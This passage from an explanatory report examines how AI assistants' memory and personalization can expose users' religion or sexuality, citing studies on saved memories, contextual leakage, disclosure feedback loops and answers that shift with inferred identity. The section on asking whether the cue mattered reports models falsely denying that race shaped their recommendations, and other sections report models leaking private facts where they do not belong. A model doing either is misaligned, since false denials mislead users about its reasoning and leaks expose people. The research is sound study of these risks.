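Here $m_1$ to $m_n$ are the memories, $q$ is the question, and $\|$ means joining pieces of text together. Pulipaka and colleagues report that many deployed assistants work this way. If the woman with the family laptop has an entry about arguments against the existence of God, the model will receive it even when she asks about headaches or a train time, and will have to identify it as irrelevant. A more selective system would supply only the memories that resemble the question, but it would be more likely to supply a memory about losing one's faith for a question about fasting than for most other questions.

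ChatGPT can also draw on old conversations that never produced a memory entry, as VentureBeat reported in *ChatGPT's memory can now reference all past conversations*. Those conversations can contain far more personal information than any entry records. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026), a model played 240 people based on data from a US health survey, and each had one conversation with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the model playing them to treat personal information as private by default and to be vague about anything too sensitive. Another model could still recover 33 to 41 per cent of the 21 traits in each profile. Real people may reveal less than simulated ones, although the researchers found a similar overall amount of disclosure in real counselling sessions. Deleting a memory entry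 doesn't remove these clues from the conversation it came from.

### 2,050 saved memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users, most of them in the United States and Europe. The participants requested copies of their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, and donated them to the researchers. ChatGPT had saved memories for 65 of the 80 participants, 2,050 in total.

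The participants had explicitly asked for very few of the memories ChatGPT created. The researchers searched the messages that led to the memories for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request behind only 84, or 4 per cent. The search may have missed some requests, because the trigger words listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 participants wrote mostly in other languages, but it would have had to miss a great many for most of the memories to have been requested.

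GPT-4o then labelled the contents. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28 per cent of the memories and *special category data* in 7 per cent. Special category data, which the GDPR gives extra protection, includes religion, health and sexual orientation. More than half of the participants (54 per cent) had at least one memory of this kind. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time.

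Health appeared in 61 per cent of the memories that contained special category data. These made up 7 per cent of the 2,050 memories, or about 144, so only about 56 contained special category data without mentioning health. Because those 56 also had to cover ethnicity, political opinions and trade union membership, among other things, memories about religion or sexual orientation were rare, probably well under 3 per cent of the total. This fits what Zaman and Garimella found in messages to ChatGPT from four other countries, where users seldom disclosed their religion and hardly ever their orientation. But even 1 per cent of the memories, about 20, could belong to as many as 20 of the 65 participants.

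A memory can also be revealing without naming a protected trait. Dash and colleagues found psychological content, such as wishes, plans, feelings and beliefs, in 52 per cent of the memories. Wishes and goals were by far the most common kind, appearing in 73 per cent of those memories. One example in the paper describes a user's fear of failure in career decisions. A memory that a student is afraid of disappointing his parents, or wants to move to another city as soon as he can, might tell his mother a great deal even if it would mean nothing to a stranger.

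### What users said and what ChatGPT inferred

On average, 84 per cent of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's messages or earlier memories. This may be the paper's best-known figure, presented as 84 per cent of memories being "directly grounded" in what users had said. The overlap fell to 47 per cent when the researchers looked only at the message that triggered the memory.

Words shared between a memory and a user's message are weak evidence that the memory is true. If a user writes "my parents are religious" and the assistant saves "user is religious", both contain the word "religious", but the memory may still be false. If earlier memories also count as support, a wrong guess that ChatGPT saved in March could make a similar guess in May look well grounded.

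A better measure is GPT-4o's judgement of whether each memory followed from the conversation. GPT-4o rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. So up to 23 per cent of the memories, or about 470, went beyond what the user had said. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because some memories came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

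Most of the inferences in the paper's examples are small. Someone asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o judged weakly supported. Someone else asked what a remark by the philosopher Schopenhauer meant, and ChatGPT saved that the user was exploring his ideas. Similarly, ChatGPT could save the woman's question as "User is exploring arguments against the existence of God". That describes her question fairly and doesn't claim that she has stopped believing, but her brother might well conclude that she has.

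OpenAI's own wording also failed to separate inferences from facts. For *CIMemories*, a test of how models use memories, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) extracted the template that OpenAI was using in September 2025 to present memories to the model. In a single sentence, the template describes the memories as "inferred from past conversations with the user" and as "factual and contextual knowledge". This gives the model little reason to treat a memory such as "User is no longer religious" as a guess.

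### OpenAI's promise about sensitive information

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024, it said it had steered ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless users asked it to, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). OpenAI makes nearly the same promise in *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page current in September 2026. Both versions give health as their only example. Dash and colleagues also cite what appear to be leaked instructions for GPT-5. By their summary, these tell the model not to remember a user's race, religion or health unless asked.

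Their data shows that ChatGPT often saved sensitive information despite this promise. About 144 memories contained special category data, but users had explicitly requested only 84 memories of any kind. Even if all 84 were sensitive, which is very unlikely, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive memories that nobody asked for. The labels are rough, so 60 is not a precise minimum. However, OpenAI promises only that it has trained ChatGPT not to save such information, and training makes a behaviour less common without ruling it out.

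OpenAI replaced this system in June 2026. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* reports that the company said saved memories often became outdated and could contradict each other. OpenAI's example was a user with one memory about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* calls the new system Dreaming. It combines information from past conversations and updates it as the user's life changes. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, users can read and correct a summary with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel.

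OpenAI's internal tests suggest that ChatGPT's new memory is much better than the old one. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that recall of facts rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and accuracy over time from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. These figures don't measure how reliably ChatGPT leaves out sensitive information. Better memory could be worse for an apostate, because a system that keeps itself up to date should replace "User observes Ramadan" with a note that the user no longer believes.

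The new controls also do less than their names suggest. OpenAI warns in its *Memory FAQ* that the summary "does not necessarily include every detail or source that Memory can reference", so the woman could find no mention of religion in her summary and still get an answer based on her question about God. An option called "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete its source. "Delete and turn off memory" leaves past chats in place. OpenAI says a list of sources may appear below an answer that used personal context. The list helps users check where an answer came from, but it could also show the woman's brother that last month's conversation exists.

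Temporary chats are safer because they don't appear in the history or use memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. This makes them similar to the session-only preferences proposed by those who favor asking users directly, and they have the same drawbacks.

The results from the 80 donors concern ChatGPT's old system. They can't show whether OpenAI keeps its promise better with the new one, or what Claude or Gemini save about their users. Even if a company keeps a promise about memory, it could still choose advertisements from the current conversation without saving anything, or from a saved wish or plan that names no protected trait.

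### Stored facts in the wrong place

An assistant that stores only what users want it to can still bring up a fact in the wrong setting. Mireshghallah and colleagues built CIMemories to test for this, using Nissenbaum's idea that privacy depends on the norms of each setting. They invented ten people, each with about 147 facts in memory, and had models write messages on each person's behalf for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease.

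The same fact can be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. GPT-5 judged whether each fact was necessary or inappropriate for each task from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from those who guard their privacy closely to those who hardly worry about it. The test used only the cases where all three judgments agreed. Each model wrote five versions of every message, and another model checked which facts they contained.

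| Model | Facts revealed at least once where they didn't belong | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The first column of figures counts a fact as revealed if it slipped out even once, in any message, so it grows with use. GPT-5's figure was 0.1 per cent after one task, 9.6 per cent after 40, and 25.1 per cent when it wrote each message five times. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a model has a probability $p$ of revealing a fact in any one message, and the messages are independent, the probability that it reveals the fact at least once in $n$ messages is

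$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each message carries a 1 per cent risk of disclosing a secret, the risk of at least one disclosure is about 39 per cent after 50 messages. Cumulative risk is the right measure for a secret, because one disclosure is enough to expose someone.

Models were fairly good at recognising which area of life a task was about but worse at choosing which facts from that area to share. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82 per cent of the necessary financial facts but also 14 per cent of the ones it should have withheld. *PiSAs* (2026), which tests assistants shared by several people, similarly found that systems had much more trouble suppressing private details that looked relevant to the task than unrelated ones. So an assistant that has stored a user's loss of faith may be more likely to reveal it when she asks about Ramadan than when she asks about a lease.

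CIMemories has several weaknesses. Its people are invented, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. It also counts a fact as revealed only if the message states it in full, so a hint that a man is gay would pass as safe. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many labels are missing from the published data, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

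Later work suggests that training can change these results in either direction. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model to judge what to share, and kept its violations below 5 per cent after 48 tasks, compared with about 26 per cent before training. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that extra training for a harmless purpose, such as making a model more helpful, can inadvertently make it worse at separating necessary memories from inappropriate ones.

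PersistBench tests what a model says to the user, whereas in CIMemories the model writes to other people. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models 200 questions, together with memories from unrelated areas of life, including religious and political beliefs, identity and intimate relationships. A model failed a question if a memory clearly and inappropriately affected at least one of its three answers. The median failure rate was 53 per cent, and rates ranged from 4 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 91 per cent for a version of Qwen3. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro about 60 per cent. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that cause failures, so ordinary users would see such failures much less often.

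A low failure rate may just mean that a model seldom uses its memory. GPT-4o failed only 13 per cent of these questions, but on 100 questions where a memory was relevant, it failed to use the memory properly 53 per cent of the time. It also had the lowest rate of violations in CIMemories, but included the fewest necessary facts. When Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only memories that closely resembled the question, they cut inappropriate use from 50 per cent to zero, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20 to 97 per cent. *BenchPreS* reports that models which follow users' stored preferences more closely also apply them more often where they don't belong.

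### How remembering leads users to reveal more

These benchmarks start with the memory already filled. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) studied how memory affects what users later say. They simulated 300 users based on US census records, each with 24 traits such as age, income, citizenship and disability. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, who each had 80 conversations with an assistant. The researchers tested four models as the assistant, including two versions of GPT-5.6.

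The assistant wrote a summary after every conversation, but it read its earlier summaries before the next conversation in only one of the two conditions. The researchers then had the assistant's model infer each user's traits from all the summaries. On average, it got 59.3 per cent right when the assistant had read its earlier summaries and 53.3 per cent when it had not. (These percentages give less weight to traits that overlap, such as personal and household income.) Most of what the summaries revealed therefore did not depend on the assistant reading earlier ones, but doing so added six percentage points, and the gap generally grew with the number of conversations.

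Kaneko and colleagues trace the extra disclosure to a feedback loop. In one of their examples, a user mentions changing shifts, and in a later conversation the assistant assumes the user works shifts. The user confirms this and adds a new detail, which goes into the next summary. With memory, the assistant brought up a trait from an earlier conversation in 38 per cent of its answers. Users' opening messages were about equally revealing with and without memory, but in later messages users disclosed the exact value of a trait 18.5 per cent of the time with memory and 12.1 per cent without. This timing suggests that users were reacting to the assistant's answers.

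To test the loop, the researchers removed all mentions of some traits from the assistant's answers for ten conversations. If each mention affected only the user's next message, this should have prevented only the disclosures in those messages. Disclosure fell by about twice that much, so each mention had also been making later mentions more likely.

Users had no good way to respond to the model's guesses. Religion and sexual orientation were not among the 24 traits, but a closeted man would face the same problem if his assistant asked how his girlfriend was. Correcting it would reveal that he has a boyfriend. If he let the mistake pass, the girlfriend would probably stay in the record, which might protect him but would make advice about his relationship useless. Declining to discuss the subject could be the worst choice. In the experiment, simulated users without citizenship declined to discuss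 their citizenship 19 percentage points more often than citizens did. After a refusal, the model's guesses shifted towards "not a citizen", which made them more accurate for users without citizenship and less accurate for citizens.

Simulated users may not react as people do, so Kaneko and colleagues ran a small trial with eight human participants. Each had 30 conversations about their own lives, half of them with the assistant's memory on. The researchers asked participants not to state any of eight traits, such as age, occupation and marital status. By the end, the model had correctly inferred between three and six of these traits for each person. For every participant, more of the correct inferences first appeared in conversations with memory on than with it off, though eight people are too few to show how large the effect is. For seven of them, the model correctly inferred at least one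 trait they didn't remember stating. Participants did not comment on 80 per cent of the assistant's assumptions.

When the assistant was told not to state, assume or ask about users' traits unless the users raised them first, inference fell to about the level without memory, and the answers stayed just as helpful. The model could still infer about half of the traits from its summaries.

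## Whether answers change with the identity a model infers

Researchers have often tested whether a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking, but mostly for gender and race. In the few tests that involve religion or sexuality, the model was told the trait outright instead of having to infer it.

### One question, two apparent users

The usual test keeps the question fixed, varies a cue to the user's identity and compares the answers. The cue can be a name, a dialect, an earlier remark or a memory entry. Researchers call the test *counterfactual* because it shows what the model would have written for somebody else. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of a football. A model may infer from the spelling "color" that the user is American and answer "brown", but it may describe a black and white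 ball to a user who writes "colour".

Ideally, a researcher would change the model's guess about the user and nothing else. Implicit personalization would then mean that

$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(B = b_0)) \neq P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(B = b_1))$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $B$ is the background the model infers, and "do" means that the researcher sets it. Jin and colleagues had no way to set the guess directly, so they rewrote each question to suggest a different background while keeping its meaning. They gave seven models, including GPT-4, 1,650 questions that Americans and Britons would tend to answer differently. All seven models' answers changed with the spelling and vocabulary. (Those models are now several generations old.)

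Chance can produce differences too, because chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), who carried out *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* for OpenAI, discuss a user who wants project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model picks each meaning half the time, whoever is asking. In a quarter of comparisons between a woman and a man, she will get the teaching projects and he will get the engineering ones. In another quarter, it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore subtract one from the other:

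$$h = h_F - h_R$$

Here $h_F$ is the share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype and $h_R$ is the share that reverse it. In this example both are 25 per cent, so $h$ is zero.

Adding a sentence to a prompt can also change the answer, whatever the sentence says. A test that compares prompts with and without "I am gay" therefore can't separate the effect of the stated sexuality from the effect of adding a sentence. It needs a third version, such as one with "I am straight".

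### Tone and emphasis

Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) included that third version when they tested ChatGPT 5.3 in March 2026 for *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* They took 50 real questions about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and break-ups from a collection that therapists had answered. They sent ChatGPT each question unchanged, then with a sentence identifying the writer as straight, then with one identifying the writer as, for example, gay, bisexual or transgender. They ran each version three times, producing 450 answers.

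The answers were about equally complete and supportive in all three versions. But when the writer was LGBTQIA+, ChatGPT mentioned the writer's identity more often and made more assumptions that the question didn't support, including occasional stereotypes. One writer felt alone and kept pushing away the people she loved. Her being a lesbian may have contributed to this, but nothing else in her question suggested it.

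The study is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. The researchers counted a behaviour as present if it appeared in any of the three runs, so a behaviour that occurred in 20 per cent of answers would be counted in about 49 per cent of their results. The added sentences also weren't quite parallel. In the published example, one version begins "I identify as straight" and the other "I am a lesbian", and the first is an odder thing to write.

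An older experiment had a similar result. When Dhingra and colleagues labelled the subject of a business biography a lesbian, GPT-3.5 wrote more about inclusivity and less about business. In both experiments the prompt included the sexual orientation, so the model didn't have to infer it.

### Recommendations

The clearest evidence that unstated traits affect advice concerns race. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) used about 120,000 generated requests for advice on choosing an American university or a neighbourhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race. Others only hinted at it, through grammar associated with a racial group or a mention of an organisation, sport or other thing that the models associated with one. The researchers then used government statistics to calculate what share of people in each recommended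 place were of the user's race.

Stating a race had a large effect on the recommendations for everyone except white users, whose recommendations were already close to the default. Hints had a smaller effect. Mentioning things associated with a race had a statistically significant effect throughout, but grammar alone made little difference. Jin and colleagues' results for dialect were also mixed. They rewrote 518 essay tasks in African-American English and in the English of second-language learners, then used a program to score the models' essays. Their paper reports a significant effect in only one of seven models. Six of the seven pass the threshold the paper sets out, but the scores moved in opposite directions in different models.

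OpenAI's study found much smaller effects. Eloundou and colleagues replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations to six OpenAI models, changing only the user's first name to suggest a different gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes affected fewer than 0.1 per cent of all pairs of answers. The rate was highest when users asked for a story, exceeding 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo but staying below 1 per cent for the other models. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. In the models the researchers checked, bias was 3 to 12 times smaller after the final stages of training than before them.

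These results are compatible with Kantharuban and colleagues' because the tests were so different. Race can plausibly matter when someone is choosing a neighbourhood, but it is irrelevant to most of what people ask ChatGPT. A first name is also a weak cue. OpenAI looked for more general differences, such as simpler language, but the figure of 0.1 per cent covers only harmful stereotypes. A religious greeting or a list of nearby mosques would probably not count as harmful, but a reader could tell from it what the model had inferred.

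OpenAI did not vary religion or sexual orientation, though changing the names may have changed the religion the models inferred. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o mini invented people to go with given names. It gave no religious affiliation to 43 per cent of those with men's names and 13 per cent of those with women's. If a model makes similar inferences about users, OpenAI's comparison of women and men also compared people the model inferred to be more and less religious, but did not measure how that difference affected the answers.

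Conversation topics can also act as cues. For *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 artificial conversations in which users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, while others fitted stereotypes about age, gender, race or social class. After a conversation full of topics stereotypically associated with Asian people, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 for a story about the user "attending a cultural festival from my culture". It wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, although the user had never mentioned their background.

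Telling the model the truth didn't always correct these assumptions. When users gave their gender at the start and then discussed topics stereotypically associated with another, Gemma 2 mentioned that other gender in 8 to 26 per cent more of its answers than after neutral topics. Both models are small, open and from 2024. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a user's favourite sport could also push the career advice of GPT-5, a later model, towards stereotypically male or female jobs.

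### What is true and what is allowed

A user may be able to ignore an unwelcome tone or a poor recommendation, but a changed fact is much harder to notice. In another of Jin and colleagues' tests, the user stated a belief, for example that the earth is round or flat, then asked about something else, such as whether vaccines cause autism. GPT-4's accuracy was 88.7 per cent when the stated belief was true and about seven percentage points lower when it was false. The model seems to have inferred from one false belief what else the user wanted to hear.

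In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested how stating a patient's religion or sexual orientation affects models' accuracy. They took 2,364 multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams and added one sentence about the patient, such as "The patient is Catholic", which they meant to have no bearing on the correct answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the nine models they tested.

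| Sentence added about the patient | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.1 (70B) | OpenBioLLM (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 89.2% | 78.4% | 84.3% | 77.4% |
| Heterosexual | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| Homosexual | −1.4 | −3.1 | −2.9 | −7.2 |
| Catholic | −0.8 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −1.9 |
| Muslim | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Atheist | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −2.2 |

Almost any added sentence made these models perform slightly worse, so "heterosexual" is a useful comparison for the other labels. The religious labels lowered performance about as much as "heterosexual" did, and few of their effects were statistically significant. "Homosexual" lowered it more, but for GPT-5.1 the difference between the two orientations could be due to chance.

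The gap was clearer when GPT-5.1 had to answer without a list of options. Its accuracy fell by 0.6 points for heterosexual patients and 3.8 for homosexual ones. In one case, cirrhosis of the liver explained a patient's kidney failure. With the word "homosexual" added, GPT-5.1 attributed the kidney failure to HIV, though nothing in the case supported this, and its confidence remained high.

This is good evidence that a label can change what a recent model presents as true. But the patient was described by a third party, and a gay user asking about his own kidneys might get a different result. Testoni and Calixto also concede that some labels may be statistically linked to certain diseases. If so, a model isn't always wrong to shift its estimate.

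For religion, the more common change is probably in what a model treats as permitted. When Kadous and colleagues added a line saying that the user was a practising believer, the advice moved closer to the rules of the user's religion. A believer may want that, but someone who has secretly stopped believing would get stricter advice because of a faith she no longer holds.

### Asking whether the cue mattered

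A worried user could ask the assistant whether her background had affected its answer. Kantharuban and colleagues asked models "Did my race influence your recommendations?" after each set of recommendations. When users had stated their race, the answer was usually yes, except for white users. When users had only hinted at it, the answer was yes at most 7.7 per cent of the time.

The researchers then checked whether the denials were true. If so, users who got a denial should have received much the same recommendations as users who gave no cue. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users.

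| Model | Said race mattered | Did not say so | No cue given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 46.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.4% | 10.9% | 9.4% |

The denials were somewhat informative, since the recommendations were much less skewed when a model denied using race than when it admitted doing so. But even when a model denied it, its recommendations were more skewed than those for users who gave no cue, so many of the denials must have been false.

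The model may not be deceiving the user deliberately. Whether race mattered depends on what the model would have recommended to someone else, and the conversation has no record of that. The model writes a plausible reply, which is usually "no" when nobody has mentioned race.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found a similar gap between models' answers about a user and what the models had inferred. When users asked directly about their own race, gender, age or class, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2 per cent of answers. The researchers also used probes like TalkTuner's to read the models' internal state. After conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 labelled the user Asian 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral ones.

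All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more candid. Neither study covered religion or sexuality. Still, if the woman asks her assistant whether it thinks she has lost her faith and it says it doesn't know, she shouldn't take that as evidence that the answers she gets are neutral.

### Leaving a congregation

This invented example shows all three effects. A man asks, "How should I tell people that I'm leaving my congregation?" In one version the assistant has no other information about him, and in the other it infers that he is Catholic because a week earlier he had mentioned his daughter's first communion.

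| | No cue | After the remark about communion |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Practical and brief | Gentle about doubt, with a line about the door always being open |
| Recommendation | Tell close friends first, then send the organisers a short note | Talk to the parish priest before telling anyone |
| What is true or allowed | He can leave whenever he likes | The Church regards baptism as permanent, so he will still count as a Catholic |

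The second answer could be useful if the guess is right, because the statement about baptism is accurate Catholic teaching and he may want to know it. But he asked how to tell people, and the assistant advised him to reconsider. If the daughter lives with her Catholic mother and he belongs to a Baptist church, the advice about the priest is useless and the statement about baptism doesn't answer his question.

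*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* provides the closest empirical data. It gave 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a message from someone who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. Only the two religions changed between messages, chosen from 14 options that included atheism and agnosticism. GPT-5.4 scored the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discouraging the move) to 7 (strongly encouraging it), and its scores agreed closely with those of six human raters on a sample.

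Compared with someone leaving Catholicism, the odds of a model supporting a change of faith were about twice as high for someone leaving atheism and 58 per cent higher for someone leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses. Claude models tended to discourage changes of faith, while the other models tended to encourage them. Llama 4 Maverick advised a Catholic drawn to agnosticism to explore their doubts through "prayer, scripture, and discussions with spiritual leaders", very close to the advice in the invented example.

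However, these users stated their religion, and changing the religion also changed the question. People who leave the Jehovah's Witnesses can lose their families, so a model that advises them differently from people leaving a mainline Protestant church may be responding to a real difference. The experiment shows that religion changes the advice, but it can't show how much the advice would change if users only hinted at their religion.

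### From stated traits to inferred ones

The evidence shows that recent models' answers change when a user's religion or sexuality is stated explicitly. The claim that they change in the same way when a model has only inferred the trait is an extrapolation from evidence on gender, race and nationality. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a paper on inferred political views, lists the traits covered by earlier research on stereotyped answers as race, disability, income, gender and age, which leaves out religion and sexuality. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised assistants affect people over time, instructed its models not to speculate about participants and calls the effect of inferred traits "an important gap".

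The findings on race may not extend to religion, because models rarely bring up religion unprompted. When Wingate and colleagues scored models' answers to everyday ethical questions for mentions of religion, the average was 0.084, where 1 would mean that every answer mentioned it. Kadous and colleagues' recognition gap, the improvement in advice after users stated their faith, also suggests that models seldom act on hints of religion. If so, someone hiding that they have left their religion is safer than the research on race suggests.

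This is less reassuring when an assistant has memory. Once the assistant has saved a guess such as "User is no longer religious", the model treats that guess as a stated trait, so the experiments with stated traits are then the relevant ones. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models sometimes use such entries where they don't belong.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether answers change when a model infers a user's identity. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a user's profile can indicate religion or sexual orientation, directly or indirectly, and they published instructions for simulating ChatGPT with any profile. A researcher could ask the same questions under two profiles that differ only in what a saved remark suggests about the user's faith, and compare the answers.

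The test would have to be large. Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a line that gives away what the model has inferred. Callihoo and colleagues collected 150 answers for each version of their questions. With that many, the chance of seeing even one such line is

$$1 - 0.999^{150} \approx 0.14$$

It would take about 3,000 answers to raise the chance to 95 per cent.

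## How tailoring could expose an apostate or a closeted user

A tailored line that appears in only one answer in a thousand can still expose someone if the wrong person reads that answer. How much the reader learns depends on what the assistant would have written for other people who asked the same question.

### What one answer reveals

As an invented example, suppose 1 per cent of the people in a religious town have secretly left its faith. When they ask about fasting, the assistant gives 60 per cent of them a purely secular answer, because something in their earlier conversations suggested that they don't believe. It gives the secular answer to only 3 per cent of the other people who ask. Everyone else in both groups gets the same advice with a religious greeting.

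The likelihood ratio of the secular answer is

$$\frac{P(\text{secular answer} \mid \text{has left the faith})}{P(\text{secular answer} \mid \text{has not})} = \frac{0.60}{0.03} = 20$$

For a reader who knows nothing else about the user, the secular answer raises the probability that the user has left the religion from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. Of 10,000 users, 100 have left and 60 of those get the secular answer, but so do 297 of the 9,900 others. That means 60 of the 357 people who get that answer are apostates. A relative who took it as proof would therefore usually accuse a believer.

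Relatives seldom start from the town's average, though. If the brother of the woman with the family laptop already thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she has stopped believing, the same answer raises his estimate to 83 per cent.

The secular answer in this example is ordinary advice about water and coffee. It doesn't mention disbelief, and the only clue is the missing greeting. An answer with the greeting would have lowered the probability from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, so the assistant's habit of treating everyone as a believer protects her as long as it treats her as one too.

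Her brother can notice a missing greeting only if he knows that other people get one, perhaps because he asked the same question on his own phone last week. Someone who has never used the assistant would see nothing odd, unless religious greetings had become so familiar in the town that people expected them.

Letting believers choose religious answers for themselves reduces this problem but may not end it. If 70 per cent of believers in the town switched the greeting on and only 10 per cent of apostates did, it would be missing for 30 per cent of believers and 90 per cent of apostates, a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of apostasy. Apostates could also switch it on as a disguise, for roughly the same reason that the woman still fasts.

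An answer that everyone gets has a ratio of 1, so it would leave her brother's odds where they were.

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, build the same idea into a formal definition for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on websites for a user. In terms of the likelihood ratio, an agent's behaviour gives a secret away if, for some action $a$ and two possible secrets $s$ and $s'$,

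$$\frac{P(a \mid s, v)}{P(a \mid s', v)} \neq 1$$

Here $v$ is everything the observer knows apart from the action, and a family member can know a great deal. A secular answer adds nothing to what the woman's brother knows if she has already told him that she no longer believes, but it may convince him if he has only noticed that she avoids evening prayers.

### A relative at the screen

If her brother can open her account, he can ask the assistant about her instead of comparing answers. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how much five assistants would disclose about an account's owner. In June and July 2026, the researchers set up accounts for invented users with 83 kinds of personal detail, including illnesses, finances and family history. These users mentioned the details while getting help with ordinary tasks and never asked the assistant to remember them. The researchers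 then checked what each assistant's memory page listed, and asked the assistant a general question about what it remembered and specific questions about each detail.

| Assistant | Details on the memory page | Details disclosed after a general question | Details disclosed after specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
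| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |

Every assistant revealed more in response to specific questions than to the general one. A relative who already suspects something knows what to ask, which a stranger who picks up the phone may not. Users also can't rely on the memory page to check what someone else could find out, especially in Gemini and Copilot, where it listed none of the details.

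Deleting everything reduced leakage much more with some assistants than with others. When the researchers asked directly about each detail, Gemini's leakage rate fell from 10.3 per cent with saved memory on to zero after deletion, and Claude's fell from 10.1 to 0.6 per cent. ChatGPT's fell only from 35.0 to 26.7 per cent, and Copilot's from 24.8 to 23.8. ChatGPT still disclosed, among other details, an invented user's coming out and estrangement from their parents. Jarin and colleagues note that on a shared account, one person might retrieve what another has tried to delete.

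The invented users had stated these details themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how readily an assistant would disclose something it had only inferred. That may make little difference to the person whose secret it is, because the man who once mentioned his boyfriend while asking for restaurant tips wasn't choosing to tell his mother.

Memory shared by several people creates more ways to expose a user. *PiSAs* measured how often private information ended up where the wrong users could see it. In one type of system, the rate was 15 to 28 per cent without memory, and 36 to 50 per cent when users had a shared memory alongside their private ones. A family account separates users even less, since it usually has no private memory.

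An observer may learn a user's religion or sexuality without asking the assistant anything. Futurism describes users who complained that ChatGPT's memory had made it fixate on certain details, often deeply personal ones. If the assistant keeps returning to a closeted man's boyfriend, it could mention him in a recipe for two while the man's mother is reading out the ingredients.

### Messages the assistant writes to others

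When an assistant writes to people who never see the user's screen, its messages could disclose a trait of the user without naming it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with recent models.

The researchers invented ten people and gave each 27 harmless memories, about things like education, hobbies, shopping and appointments, plus three memories pointing to one sensitive trait. The ten traits included Judaism, Islam, pregnancy, type 1 diabetes and financial distress. The model then had to answer a routine message on the person's behalf, such as a request from a coordinator booking a hotel or planning a company dinner. None of the messages was designed to draw out private information.

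A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, played the recipient. It read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the sender's private traits. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers also had each model answer the same messages without the three sensitive memories, and subtracted the results:

$$\text{leakage} = \text{average of} \left( \max_{i} I(y_i) - \max_{i} I(y_i^{\varnothing}) \right)$$

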